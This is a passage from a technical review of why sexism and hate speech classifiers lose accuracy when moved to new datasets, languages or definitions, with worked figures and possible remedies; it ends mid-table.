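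In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on EDOS combined with Samory and colleagues' dataset. They tested it on EXIST tweets, a set of Reddit posts labelled for misogyny, and the sentences about women in HateCheck, a collection of short texts written to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The classifier did poorly on HateCheck. They didn't train classifiers on the target datasets for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to poor transfer and how much to the difficulty of the sentences.

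In their main experiment, they removed part of the training data. Removing up to half of it at random made little difference on held-out texts from the source datasets, and the pattern was similar on EXIST and the Reddit posts. If half the labelled texts work about as well as all of them, labelling more of the same kind is unlikely to reduce the transfer loss much.

### A Polish test of general detectors on misogyny

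Classifiers for harmful language in general are often easier to obtain than sexism classifiers. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) measured how well the general classifiers detect misogyny. She fine-tuned two Polish BERT models on BAN-PL, a dataset of posts from the social network Wykop.pl labelled for harmful content. She then tested them unchanged on Facebook comments about a media controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. For comparison, she also trained both models on other comments from the Facebook set.

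| Model | BAN-PL, trained on BAN-PL | Misogyny, trained on BAN-PL | Misogyny, trained on misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

BERT lost 31 points of macro F1. Of these, 12 came from the misogyny comments being harder to classify, and the other 19 were recoverable. HerBERT lost 32 points, of which 25 were recoverable.

The two models made very different mistakes. The published accuracy and F1 figures are enough to work out how many comments of each kind each model classified correctly. If the 174 test comments had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 84 were misogynistic or stereotyping and 90 were neutral, which gives these flags:

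| Model and training data | Misogynistic or stereotyping comments flagged | Neutral comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT, BAN-PL | 36 of 84 | 25 of 90 |
| Polish BERT, misogyny | 65 of 84 | 24 of 90 |
| HerBERT, BAN-PL | 61 of 84 | 60 of 90 |
| HerBERT, misogyny | 55 of 84 | 12 of 90 |

The BERT model trained on BAN-PL missed more than half of the misogynistic and stereotyping comments. Training on the target corpus raised its recall with almost no change in how often it wrongly flagged comments. HerBERT flagged 73% of the misogynistic and stereotyping comments but also 67% of the neutral ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. Macro F1 alone would suggest that the two models failed in much the same way.

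The test changed the definition HerBERT had to apply as well as the text. A comment that insulted Lewandowska without referring to her gender could count as harmful under BAN-PL's definition but neutral in the misogyny set. Some of HerBERT's wrong flags may have been correct under BAN-PL's definition, which it was trained on. The recoverable loss therefore includes loss from the change in definition, and a sexism classifier moved to new text under the same definition might lose less.

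The labels are also uncertain. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, labelled all 867 comments, and an expert decided the cases where they disagreed. The expert also labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 79% of them and with Grok 4.3 on 73%. If both models made the same mistake, it would usually have stayed in the dataset. Labelling mistakes could explain part of the 12 points that BERT didn't recover by training on the target.

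The misogyny set has only 174 test comments, so each accuracy figure for it has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points. The recoverable losses are too large to be due to chance, but the difference between BERT and HerBERT after training on the target could easily be due to chance. The set sizes in the paper add up to 1,041 comments, but the stated 60:20:20 split suggests that the training figure of 693 includes the validation comments. If the validation and test comments were instead the same, the target-trained results would be too high.

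Gajewska also tested two ready-made safety classifiers for screening content. On the misogyny comments, HerBERT-Guard scored 0.686 and Bielik-Guard 0.632, both better than the models trained on BAN-PL. HerBERT-Guard had scored 0.749 on BAN-PL, and Gajewska emphasises that the drop was only 6 points. But BAN-PL was also a new corpus for HerBERT-Guard, so the drop doesn't measure its loss from source to target. The more useful comparison is with the 0.760 that HerBERT reached after training on misogyny.

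### Results for hate speech in general

Most transfer tests cover hate speech or abusive language against any group, so they are only indirect evidence about sexism. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points in tests that Swamy and colleagues ran on four Twitter datasets in 2019. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) gives 20 to 40 points as the most common drop across several such experiments, and notes that BERT seems to transfer better than older methods.

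A more recent set of tests uses AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, trained BERT on three hate speech datasets and tested each version on all three, plus ETHOS, a small set of social media comments, and HateCheck:

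| Trained on | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.663 |
| HateXplain | 0.666 | 0.866 | 0.777 | 0.711 | 0.600 |
| Stormfront | 0.601 | 0.663 | 0.845 | 0.737 | 0.659 |

Losses can be much larger in one direction than in the other. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, a classifier trained on the large and varied Measuring Hate Speech dataset came within 5 points of one trained on Stormfront posts. When the classifier was trained on Stormfront and tested on Measuring Hate Speech, the recoverable loss was 27 points. Training on a broad corpus may prepare a classifier for a narrow one better than the reverse, but three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

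If a classifier's AUC on the new corpus is close to its AUC on the source corpus, it still ranks texts about as well as before. But its original threshold may be far too high or too low for the new corpus, so a transfer test should also report recall and the false positive rate at that threshold.

Fine-tuned large language models usually lost less performance than BERT on new corpora. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.907 on that dataset and between 0.826 and 0.941 on the other four. Larger models did not always transfer well, though. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on HateXplain, reached 0.924 on that dataset but only 0.524 on HateCheck, little better than guessing. It scored 0.965 on HateCheck after training on Measuring Hate Speech, so the choice of training corpus mattered far more than model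 size.

Models that score about the same on the source corpus can perform very differently on a new one. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, studied hate speech that uses hints, sarcasm or coded words instead of slurs. They fine-tuned newer models that, like BERT, turn texts into lists of numbers, though most are built from large language models. These models improved macro F1 over the best earlier methods by at most 1.1 points when training and test texts came from the same dataset, and by up to 20.4 points when they came from different ones.

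Transfer between languages is a harder test. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on English hate speech and got a macro F1 of 0.96 on English texts but only 0.78 on French ones. Fine-tuning the same model on French instead raised the French score to 0.94, recovering 16 of the 18 points lost. On German texts, the English classifier scored 0.69, while one trained on German scored 0.90. Llama had already learned all these languages in pre-training, so a model pre-trained only on English would probably lose much more.

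All these experiments train a classifier on one research dataset and test it on another, and researchers often build those datasets by searching for abusive posts. Tonneau and colleagues' *HateDay* uses a random day of tweets, so it is a better guide to ordinary use. Detectors reached an average precision of 9.4% there, which is far too low for removing posts automatically.

Average precision falls from 40% on academic datasets partly because the detectors transfer poorly and partly because hate speech is rare. To separate these effects, a researcher could remove hateful texts from the academic test sets until only 0.7% of the remaining texts were hateful, as in *HateDay*, and then measure average precision again. Any remaining difference from the *HateDay* score would show how much harder everyday tweets are for these detectors. Splitting that difference further would require a detector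 trained on random tweets, and many tweets would have to be labelled to find enough hateful ones. *HateDay*'s 240,000 labelled tweets contain only about 1,700 hateful ones, spread over eight languages.

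## Finding the cause of the loss

A classifier can do worse on a new corpus because the texts are different, because sexist texts are rarer or more common, or because people would label the same text differently. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, moving the classification threshold can compensate when sexist texts are rarer, but it can't make the classifier apply a new definition of sexism.

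### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a text and *y* its label. P(*x*) is how often texts like *x* occur, and P(*y*) is the base rate. P(*y* given *x*) is the chance that labellers would call that text sexist, and P(*x* given *y*) describes what the texts in each class look like. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same:

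| | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Training tweets were about television, and the new posts are about video games |
| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | A platform bans some users, and sexist posts fall from 10% to 2% |
| Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*) | A new codebook no longer counts criticism of feminism as sexist |

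Label shift changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate, because the scores of sexist texts keep the same distribution, and so do those of non-sexist texts. A researcher can check for label shift by comparing recall and the false positive rate on the new texts with their values on the source corpus.

Covariate shift can change recall, the false positive rate or both. Sexist texts with unfamiliar wording get low scores, and harmless texts with familiar keywords get high ones. Researchers can check for this by labeling some target texts under the source codebook. If the classifier still gets them wrong, a change in the definition of sexism can't be the reason.

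Concept shift produces errors mostly in one direction. A narrower definition of sexism lowers precision, because the classifier keeps flagging texts that no longer count, and a broader one usually lowers recall. The example in the table comes from real projects. Samory and colleagues' codebook has a category for rejecting feminism, while annotators for *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) had to label criticism of feminism as a theory "Not Sexist" and only abuse of feminists as people "Sexist". The classifier gives a text the same score whichever codebook is used, so detecting the change requires people to label the same texts under both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that correcting for concept shift requires some new information about the labels, such as newly labelled examples.

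With both sets of labels, a researcher can also work out how much each cause contributes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average error into two parts, which for a sexism classifier are:

part due to the texts = error on target texts under the source definition − error on source texts

part due to the labels = error on target texts under the target definition − error on target texts under the source definition

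Suppose a classifier is wrong on 15% of source texts, 22% of target texts labeled under the source definition of sexism, and 30% of the same target texts labeled under the target definition (invented figures). The change in texts accounts for 7 points of the loss, and the change in definition accounts for the other 8.

This works best when the two corpora overlap. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures the effect of changed labels only on kinds of text that occur in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of that effect is ill-defined where the corpora don't overlap. A codebook written for tweets, for example, may have no rule for a short story with a sexist narrator.

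### Shortcuts in the training data

Covariate shift hurts a classifier most when it has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make a text sexist. Such a shortcut let Samory and colleagues reach a macro F1 of 73% on the older tweets' original labels using only a list of gendered words. The sexist and non-sexist tweets were about different subjects, so a few words were enough to separate them. A classifier that relied only on these words would score reasonably well in testing but then flag harmless posts about people's mothers as sexist.

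Their word-count model learned other shortcuts. "Rt", which only marks a tweet as a retweet, had a weight of 2.89 towards the sexist label, almost as high as the 2.94 for "girl".

The name "Kat", which belongs to a television host, was the third strongest cue for the non-sexist class, with a weight of −1.07. At least one of the tweets attacking her used the hashtag of My Kitchen Rules, an Australian television show. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found that this show also dominated the abusive tweets in the later part of the same collection. The name is useless as a cue elsewhere, and it could lower the sexism score of a sexist remark about another Kat.

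Such shortcuts help explain why the F1 of word-count models fell from about 90% to below 70% on minimally edited examples. A classifier unaffected by the edits would give both versions of a text the same label, so its macro F1 could not exceed 50%. The models therefore responded to some of the edits, but they relied heavily on words that the edits didn't change.

After Samory and colleagues added edited examples to the training data, "rt" and "Kat" were no longer among the five strongest cues for their classes. The strongest non-sexist cues became "people", "kid" and "person". These may partly be a new shortcut, since replacing "women" with "people" is an easy way to make a sentence non-sexist. But the retrained models caught 1 to 10 percentage points more of the unedited sexist texts, so they had learned more than the editors' habits.

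Anyone can run the gendered-word test on their own training data in a few minutes. If the word list scores nearly as well as the fine-tuned classifier, the classifier's test score is weak evidence that it can detect sexism.

### Polite sexism and contested texts

Perspective's toxicity score did poorly on the tweets in Samory and colleagues' data, even with the threshold that worked best on the training data. Within the benevolent set, sexist tweets scored higher than non-sexist ones, but lower than the *non-sexist* tweets in the hostile set. A threshold low enough to catch polite sexism would therefore also flag a lot of ordinary rudeness.

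A fine-tuned classifier can have the same weakness if most of its sexist training examples are insults. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Need a woman so that chores can be taken care of", which has no slur or hostile phrasing for a classifier to detect.

Samory and colleagues used a regression to predict whether BERT classified each text correctly. The regression included the text's category, its phrasing, its source dataset and the number of raters who agreed on its label, so it could separate the effects of factors that often occur together. Tweets from the benevolent set and texts endorsing inequality were especially hard for BERT to classify, and it was less accurate when the raters disagreed.

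In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared models' error rates on comments that annotators agreed and disagreed about. Three native speakers labelled each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Two fine-tuned BERT-style models and GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model from OpenAI, were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that split the annotators and on 9% to 23% of the others. When three annotators split two to one, one chosen at random disagrees with the majority a third of the time, so much of the models' error on these comments is about what we would expect from a person.

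A target corpus with more contested texts will produce a loss for this reason alone. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked whether this explained why most models did worse on Egyptian comments. They calculated each model's error rate at every level of agreement across the three dialects, then applied those rates to the mix of comments in each test set. Differences in the mix accounted for at most 0.027 of macro F1, while the gaps for the prompted language models were between 0.07 and 0.17. The same calculation works for any feature recorded for both corpora, such as topic or length.

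They also found that models with similar scores can make opposite errors. The better fine-tuned model had a macro F1 of 0.771 and GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.799. But GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were mostly comments it wrongly flagged as sexist, including religious advice about modest dress, while the fine-tuned models missed 73 sexist comments that it caught. Of those, 21 were generalisations about women inside a longer comment and 20 were prescriptive or benevolent statements about gender roles. All three annotators had labelled 35 of the 73 as sexist, so many of them weren't borderline cases.

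### Separating the dataset from the language

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, divided a transfer loss into a part due to the dataset and a part due to the language. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and tested it unchanged on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. The move to English MLMA changes only the dataset, so they attributed that loss to the dataset and any further loss to the language:

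| Test set | Macro F1 | Total loss | Dataset part | Language part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 0.795 | – | – | – |
| MLMA English | 0.431 | 0.364 | 0.364 | – |
| MLMA French | 0.366 | 0.429 | 0.364 | 0.065 |
| MLMA Arabic | 0.254 | 0.541 | 0.364 | 0.177 |

They conclude that the dataset matters far more than the language, and mainly blame differences in how people labelled the texts. Their experiment covers offensive language of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about sexism.

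The dataset part also mixes all three kinds of shift. The topics differ because MLMA's creators searched for words about identity groups. The definition of "offensive" differs because Ren and colleagues counted an MLMA text as offensive unless its only label was "normal". A text labelled "fearful" therefore counts as offensive. The share of offensive texts also differs, at about 88% of the English MLMA texts and about 28% of the OLID test posts.

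The published results allow a rough estimate of how much the base rate contributes. On OLID, the classifier caught 67.9% of the offensive posts, and its macro F1 implies a false positive rate of about 10%. If both rates stayed the same on a corpus with 88% offensive posts, macro F1 would be about 0.61. So about half of the dataset part of the loss (0.18 of 0.364) would occur even if the classifier recognised offensive texts in MLMA as well as it did in OLID.

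The language part is probably too small for a similar reason. The French and Arabic texts are 80% and 73% offensive, and these more balanced classes would give a macro F1 of about 0.68 and 0.72 at the original error rates. Measured from those scores, the language part rises to about 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. The dataset part is 0.18 without the base rate, so it is no longer clearly the larger of the two. These figures are approximate because macro F1 can't be split exactly into parts, but they show why a researcher should account for the base rate before looking for other causes.

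### Reclaimed slurs, dialect, irony, quotation and new words

**Reclaimed slurs.** People sometimes use a slur for their own group to show solidarity. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), nine annotators from the women's group judged 100 texts containing "bitch". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was only 0.33 on whether the word was derogatory and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report the text if a woman had written it. A classifier that sees only the text gives it the same score whoever wrote it.

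The evidence that automatic tools score reclaimed slurs inaccurately is stronger for racial slurs than for "bitch". For texts containing the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 otherwise. For "bitch", the gap was 0.18 if the author was a woman and 0.22 otherwise. The samples were small, and Chance and colleagues recruited the annotators through AI research groups.

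**Dialect.** *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises two 2019 studies of classifiers trained on hate speech and abuse datasets. In one, the classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The other found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of the five datasets it tested. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias comes from the labels.

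Dialect can have a large effect in emotion detection, a related task. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% in African American English. The difference was smaller for Bazaid and Zubiaga's fine-tuned models. Their error rates were at most 3.6 percentage points higher on the most dialectal quarter of comments than on the least dialectal quarter, which could be due to chance.

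**Irony.** One tweet in Samory and colleagues' rating form, "when I play Sims 3, I put my wifes bed in the kitchen", is a joke that relies on a stereotype it never states. Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by hand and put 18 sexist comments in a category for sarcasm, metaphor and insults aimed at an individual woman. Both fine-tuned models missed 14 of these, and GPT-5.6 Terra caught nine of those 14. *Beyond Binary Classification* also found that larger language models were better at recognising subtle sexism.

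**Quotation.** A person who writes "she's a slut" uses the insult, while one who writes "don't call her a slut" only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that classifiers that miss this difference flag people objecting to abuse. These errors may have little effect on overall results. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), researchers removed quoted passages from replies opposing hate speech and replaced common slurs with "person". Average toxicity scores barely changed, probably because such mentions were rare. Mentions are more common in a corpus like EXIST, which deliberately includes reports and criticism of sexism.

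*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English words, including "ratchet" and "tart", that gained an insulting sense while keeping an ordinary one. A classifier trained before the insult spread may miss it, and one trained afterwards may wrongly flag a post that uses "ratchet" to mean the tool.

This effect is hard to measure just by testing on later texts, because the share of hateful posts can change too. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from Singapore. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, and they suggest that models rely too much on older meanings. But the share of posts that were hateful also fell, from about 50% to 29%. These figures can be inferred from the non-hateful F1 of one small model that flagged almost nothing. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 recall and false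 positive rate, this change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, accounting for about four-fifths of the fall.

Their other experiment avoids the problem by replacing a word in each of 341 sentences with a newer one of the same meaning, which shouldn't affect whether the sentence is hateful. GPT-4o classified the two versions differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and four RoBERTa models trained to detect hate speech did so in between 3.5% and 6.5%. New words cause errors, but this test gives no reason to expect that they alone explain a large transfer loss.

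### Reading 100 errors

The most direct way to find out which of these problems matters in a particular corpus is to read the classifier's mistakes. Before starting, compare recall and the false positive rate with their source values, because nobody can see a change of base rate in an individual text. If only precision has changed, the base rate is the likely cause and the threshold needs adjusting. Otherwise:

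1. Draw 100 errors at random from the labelled target sample. If the sample contains extra flagged texts, weight the draw so that wrong flags and misses appear in their true proportions.
2. Have two people label each text again under both the source and the target definition, without seeing the classifier's score or the recorded label. This identifies labelling mistakes and differences of definition.
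3. Set aside the texts that nobody can judge without the conversation around them.
4. For each remaining text, write down what probably misled the classifier, then test the guess by changing that feature. If replacing "girl" with "child" in a harmless post lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.20, the word was the cause.
5. Count the errors in each group and start with the largest.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's analysis is a useful model for step 4. They began with categories from the EDOS dataset and added new ones, such as religious advice, when a pattern recurred. However, they used only one reader. Using two would show how much the categories depend on personal judgement.

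The tally below is invented. It describes a classifier that someone has moved from tweets to comments on a video site.

| Cause | Wrong flags | Misses | Total | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered word or slur in a harmless comment | 31 | 0 | 31 | Train on harmless target comments that contain these words |
| Polite or benevolent sexism | 0 | 17 | 17 | Label more examples of it |
| Different definition | 9 | 4 | 13 | Relabel the training texts under the target definition |
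| Quotation or criticism of sexism | 11 | 0 | 11 | Add labelled examples of both use and mention |
| Irony | 2 | 6 | 8 | Send uncertain cases to a larger model |
| Missing context | 2 | 5 | 7 | Give the labellers and the classifier the preceding comment |
| Wrong label | 4 | 3 | 7 | Correct the test labels |
| New word or meaning | 1 | 5 | 6 | Add recent examples |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | |

Harmless comments with a gendered word or slur are the largest group, so the first step is to label more of them for training. The lead of 31 to 17 is about two standard errors, which is enough to act on, but the order of the smaller groups could easily be due to chance. A moderator who worries mainly about missed sexism would rank only the misses and start with polite sexism.

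The tally leaves out the comments the classifier got right, so it doesn't show how often the classifier fails on each kind of comment. If the classifier correctly ignored another 2,000 harmless comments with gendered words, those 31 errors would point to a few words or phrases instead of a general weakness. So before paying for new labels, it is worth reading some comments of the same kind that the classifier got right.

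## Adapting the classifier to a new corpus

When a classifier performs worse on a new corpus, the remedies range from adjusting its decision threshold, which takes a day or so of labelling, to replacing it with a large language model. All of them need a labelled test sample from the new corpus to show whether they worked.

### Resetting the threshold

A classifier can rank the texts of a new corpus well while giving nearly all of them scores that are too high or too low. Choosing a new threshold fixes this without retraining. The researcher labels a random sample of the target texts and uses it to choose a threshold based on F1, a minimum precision, or how serious each kind of error is. Girón and colleagues compare classifiers by AUC partly because a small amount of data is enough to choose a new threshold.

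Each corpus needs its own threshold. For example, a Perspective threshold that suits the benevolent tweets relabelled by Samory and colleagues flags too much ordinary rudeness in the hostile set.

If 10% of the target texts are sexist, a random sample of 400 contains about 40 sexist texts, and recall at any given threshold has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 0.14. If only 1% are sexist, the sample contains about four, which is far too few to estimate recall. Labelling extra high-scoring texts helps, as it does in a transfer test. Choosing the threshold after Platt scaling also helps, because the scaling uses all the labels instead of relying on the few texts that score close to the threshold.

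Moving the threshold can't improve a poor ranking of texts. The BERT model that Girón and colleagues trained on Measuring Hate Speech had an AUC of 0.869 on that dataset, 0.797 on Stormfront and 0.663 on HateCheck. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts followed two bell curves of equal width, the threshold that is equally accurate on both classes would correctly classify 79% of texts on the source corpus, 72% on Stormfront and 62% on HateCheck, compared with 50% for random guessing.

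### Pre-training on unlabelled target text

Continued pre-training repeats BERT's gap-filling exercise on text from the target corpus, which exposes the model to new slang, spellings and topics in context. The researcher then fine-tunes the model on the original labelled texts. This requires no new labels, but someone who has only downloaded a finished classifier can't do it without those texts.

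The EDOS organisers encouraged this approach by releasing a million unlabelled posts from Gab and another million from Reddit (*Stanford MLab at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, 2023). One pass over all two million posts processes about 48 times as many texts as three epochs of fine-tuning on the 14,000 labelled comments, so the extra step takes much more computing time.

*LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues, 2023) bases its EDOS system on continued pre-training, then compares ordinary fine-tuning with multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks at once. The two methods did equally well on the yes-or-no task. Multi-task learning was better at sorting comments into the four categories, and ordinary fine-tuning was better for the eleven finer types. The unlabelled posts used for continued pre-training came from the same platforms as the labelled ones,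 so results on EDOS can't show how much it helps on a new corpus.

HateBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained further on a million posts from banned Reddit communities, provides some evidence on that. Cheremetiev and colleagues list results for two earlier methods of training hate speech classifiers, each tried with both BERT and HateBERT. Across eight tests on unseen datasets, switching to HateBERT changed macro F1 by −1.5 to +2.8 points, with an average gain of half a point. The largest gain was on a dataset drawn partly from Reddit. Pre-training on the target corpus itself might help more, since HateBERT's extra text didn't come from any of these test sets.

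Unlabelled text doesn't show which posts count as sexist, so continued pre-training on it can't teach a classifier a new definition of sexism. Continued pre-training makes the most sense when the sexist posts the classifier misses contain unfamiliar words.

### Pooling datasets and adding edited examples

A classifier trained on several datasets is less likely to rely on patterns specific to any one of them. Samory and colleagues pooled the older tweets, the "call me sexist, but" tweets and the questionnaire statements, then cut the pool to 1,000 texts so that its size wouldn't give it an advantage. They then made a second version by replacing half of the non-sexist training texts with minimally edited examples. BERT trained on this second version had the highest average F1 across their seven test sets.

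That average exaggerates the benefit of the edits, because in three of the seven test sets every non-sexist text was an edited example. On the questionnaire statements, BERT's F1 was 0.63 with edited examples in training and 0.60 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On test sets without edits, models trained on edited examples generally did slightly better, but again within the margin of error. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports a fairer test, which kept edited examples out of every test set and included datasets that weren't used for training.

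Edited examples can also cause false alarms. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on harmless texts that contain gendered words or the names of identity groups. Classifiers trained on edited examples wrongly flagged more of these texts than classifiers trained on the originals. The problem was worse when the edits changed a core feature of sexism or hate speech. For example, if a worker changes "women can't drive" to "people can't drive", a classifier can learn from this pair that any sentence containing the word "women" is sexist.

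Samory and colleagues' word-count model shows signs of this. When its training data included edited examples, its five strongest cues for sexism were "sexist", "girl", "women", "man" and "girls", and the weight of "girl" rose from 2.94 to 3.28.

Sen and colleagues found that a more varied set of edits reduces the false alarms. Asking for some edits that keep the gendered word and change the claim, such as "women can drive", is one way to add variety. Having a language model write the edits would be cheaper, but *People Make Better Edits* (2023) concludes that edits written by people work better for detecting harmful language. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison is worth repeating.

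Pooling on a much larger scale has given mixed results for sexism. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related problems. After removing 25,147 duplicates, they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on the remaining examples, which numbered about 650,000. On the EVALITA misogyny tweets, training on the whole pool gave a macro F1 of 0.810, compared with 0.748 for training on those tweets alone. On EDOS, the pool gave 0.837, compared with 0.850 for EDOS alone. EDOS has 3.5 times as many training texts as the EVALITA set, so outside data had less to add.

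Pooling datasets works badly when they define sexism differently. If a pool includes both EDOS and EXIST, similar complaints about unequal pay will have opposite labels, and a BERT classifier with a single score can only learn to score them somewhere in between. Edman and colleagues reduced this problem by naming the category in each question to the model, so that it could learn a separate standard for each label. With BERT, it is simpler to relabel the datasets that don't fit the target definition or leave them out.

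### Fine-tuning on target labels

Further training on labelled target texts can teach a classifier new vocabulary and a new definition of sexism at the same time. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates overwrite what the classifier learned from the source texts. Nothing prevents this if the new training data contains no source texts.

Ren and colleagues measured both the benefit and the damage of further training for offensive language in general. They first trained a multilingual BERT classifier on the English OLID posts, then trained it further on 50, 200 or 500 MLMA texts in one language. They compared it with a fresh copy of multilingual BERT fine-tuned on the same MLMA texts. The existing classifier did better when there were few labels, so some of what it had learned from OLID was still useful.

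With 50 or 200 English texts, the fresh copy repeatedly gave every test text the same label, and the existing classifier sometimes did too. About 88% of the English MLMA texts are offensive, so a sample of 50 contains only about six that aren't. Training became reliable in all three languages only at 500 texts, when the English sample contained about 59 inoffensive ones. In sexism projects, the sexist texts are usually the rare ones. If 10% of the texts are sexist, a random sample of 500 contains only about 50 of them, which is another reason to search for training texts instead of sampling them at random.

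Ren and colleagues also tried three kinds of joint training, which used OLID together with about 6,500 MLMA texts in all three languages:

- **Simple mixing** combines all the texts and trains on them together.
- **Balanced sampling** draws the smaller languages more often. It makes each language's share of the training proportional to the fifth root of its number of texts, which lowers the share of English from 81% to 43%.
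- **Replay** continues training the existing classifier on the MLMA texts, adding three OLID posts for every ten of them.

The table gives macro F1. The last row is calculated from the share of offensive texts in each test set.

| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| Then 500 English texts | 0.435 | 0.510 | – | – |
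| Then 500 French texts | 0.530 | – | 0.608 | – |
| Then 500 Arabic texts | 0.655 | – | – | 0.684 |
| Simple mixing | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| Replay | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
| Flag every text | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

On the target texts, training on 500 labeled texts in one language worked nearly as well as joint training on the full set. The French and Arabic gains are large, but the English result is only 4 points better than flagging every text. On OLID, scores fell 14 to 36 points after training on the 500 target texts, compared with 3 to 4 points after joint training. Ren and colleagues describe the first drop as four to nine times as large as the second.

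The damage also varied a lot between runs. After training on 500 English texts, the three runs had macro F1 scores of 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248 on OLID. The last is close to the 0.22 that a classifier would get by flagging every post, so that run had probably learned to call almost everything offensive. The drop was also largest after training on English, which has the highest share of offensive texts, and smallest after Arabic, which has the lowest. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a shift in the classifier's output scores, which a new threshold for OLID would correct. Comparing AUC on OLID before and after the extra training would help test this, but Ren and colleagues report only macro F1.

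A platform that wants one classifier for all its content should mix some of the old training texts with the new ones to limit forgetting. Forgetting doesn't matter to a researcher who uses the adapted classifier only on the target corpus and keeps a copy of the original.

Another way to prevent forgetting is to leave the language model unchanged and train only a small classifier on the numbers it produces for each text. Cheremetiev and colleagues tried this with NV-Embed, a seven-billion-parameter model. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, macro F1 was less than 2 points lower than with full fine-tuning. On an unseen dataset it was as much as 8 points lower, so the method is better suited to adapting to a corpus with labels than to transferring to one without them.

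### Large language models as classifiers

A researcher can also give a large language model a definition of sexism and ask it to judge each text. The researcher can then change the definition just by editing the prompt. But small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which differently worded prompts with the same meaning produced inconsistent answers, and prompted models struggled with implicit sexism.

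The number of examples in a prompt can also greatly affect performance. When Muhammad and colleagues gave GPT-5 five examples of sexism in Hausa, it had an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa and 0.81 for BERT. With ten examples, its F1 fell to 0.73. None of the prompts with examples that Edman and colleagues tried did as well as their prompt without any. Prompts, like thresholds, therefore need testing on labelled target texts.

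Girón and colleagues got steadier results by breaking the judgement into ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, or only quotes hateful language without endorsing it. They put each question to a language model separately, so that one answer couldn't influence another. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled texts, then turned the ten answers into a verdict.

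The table gives each classifier's average AUC on the four datasets it wasn't trained on. The second row is calculated from the published results for the same test sets.

| Method | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
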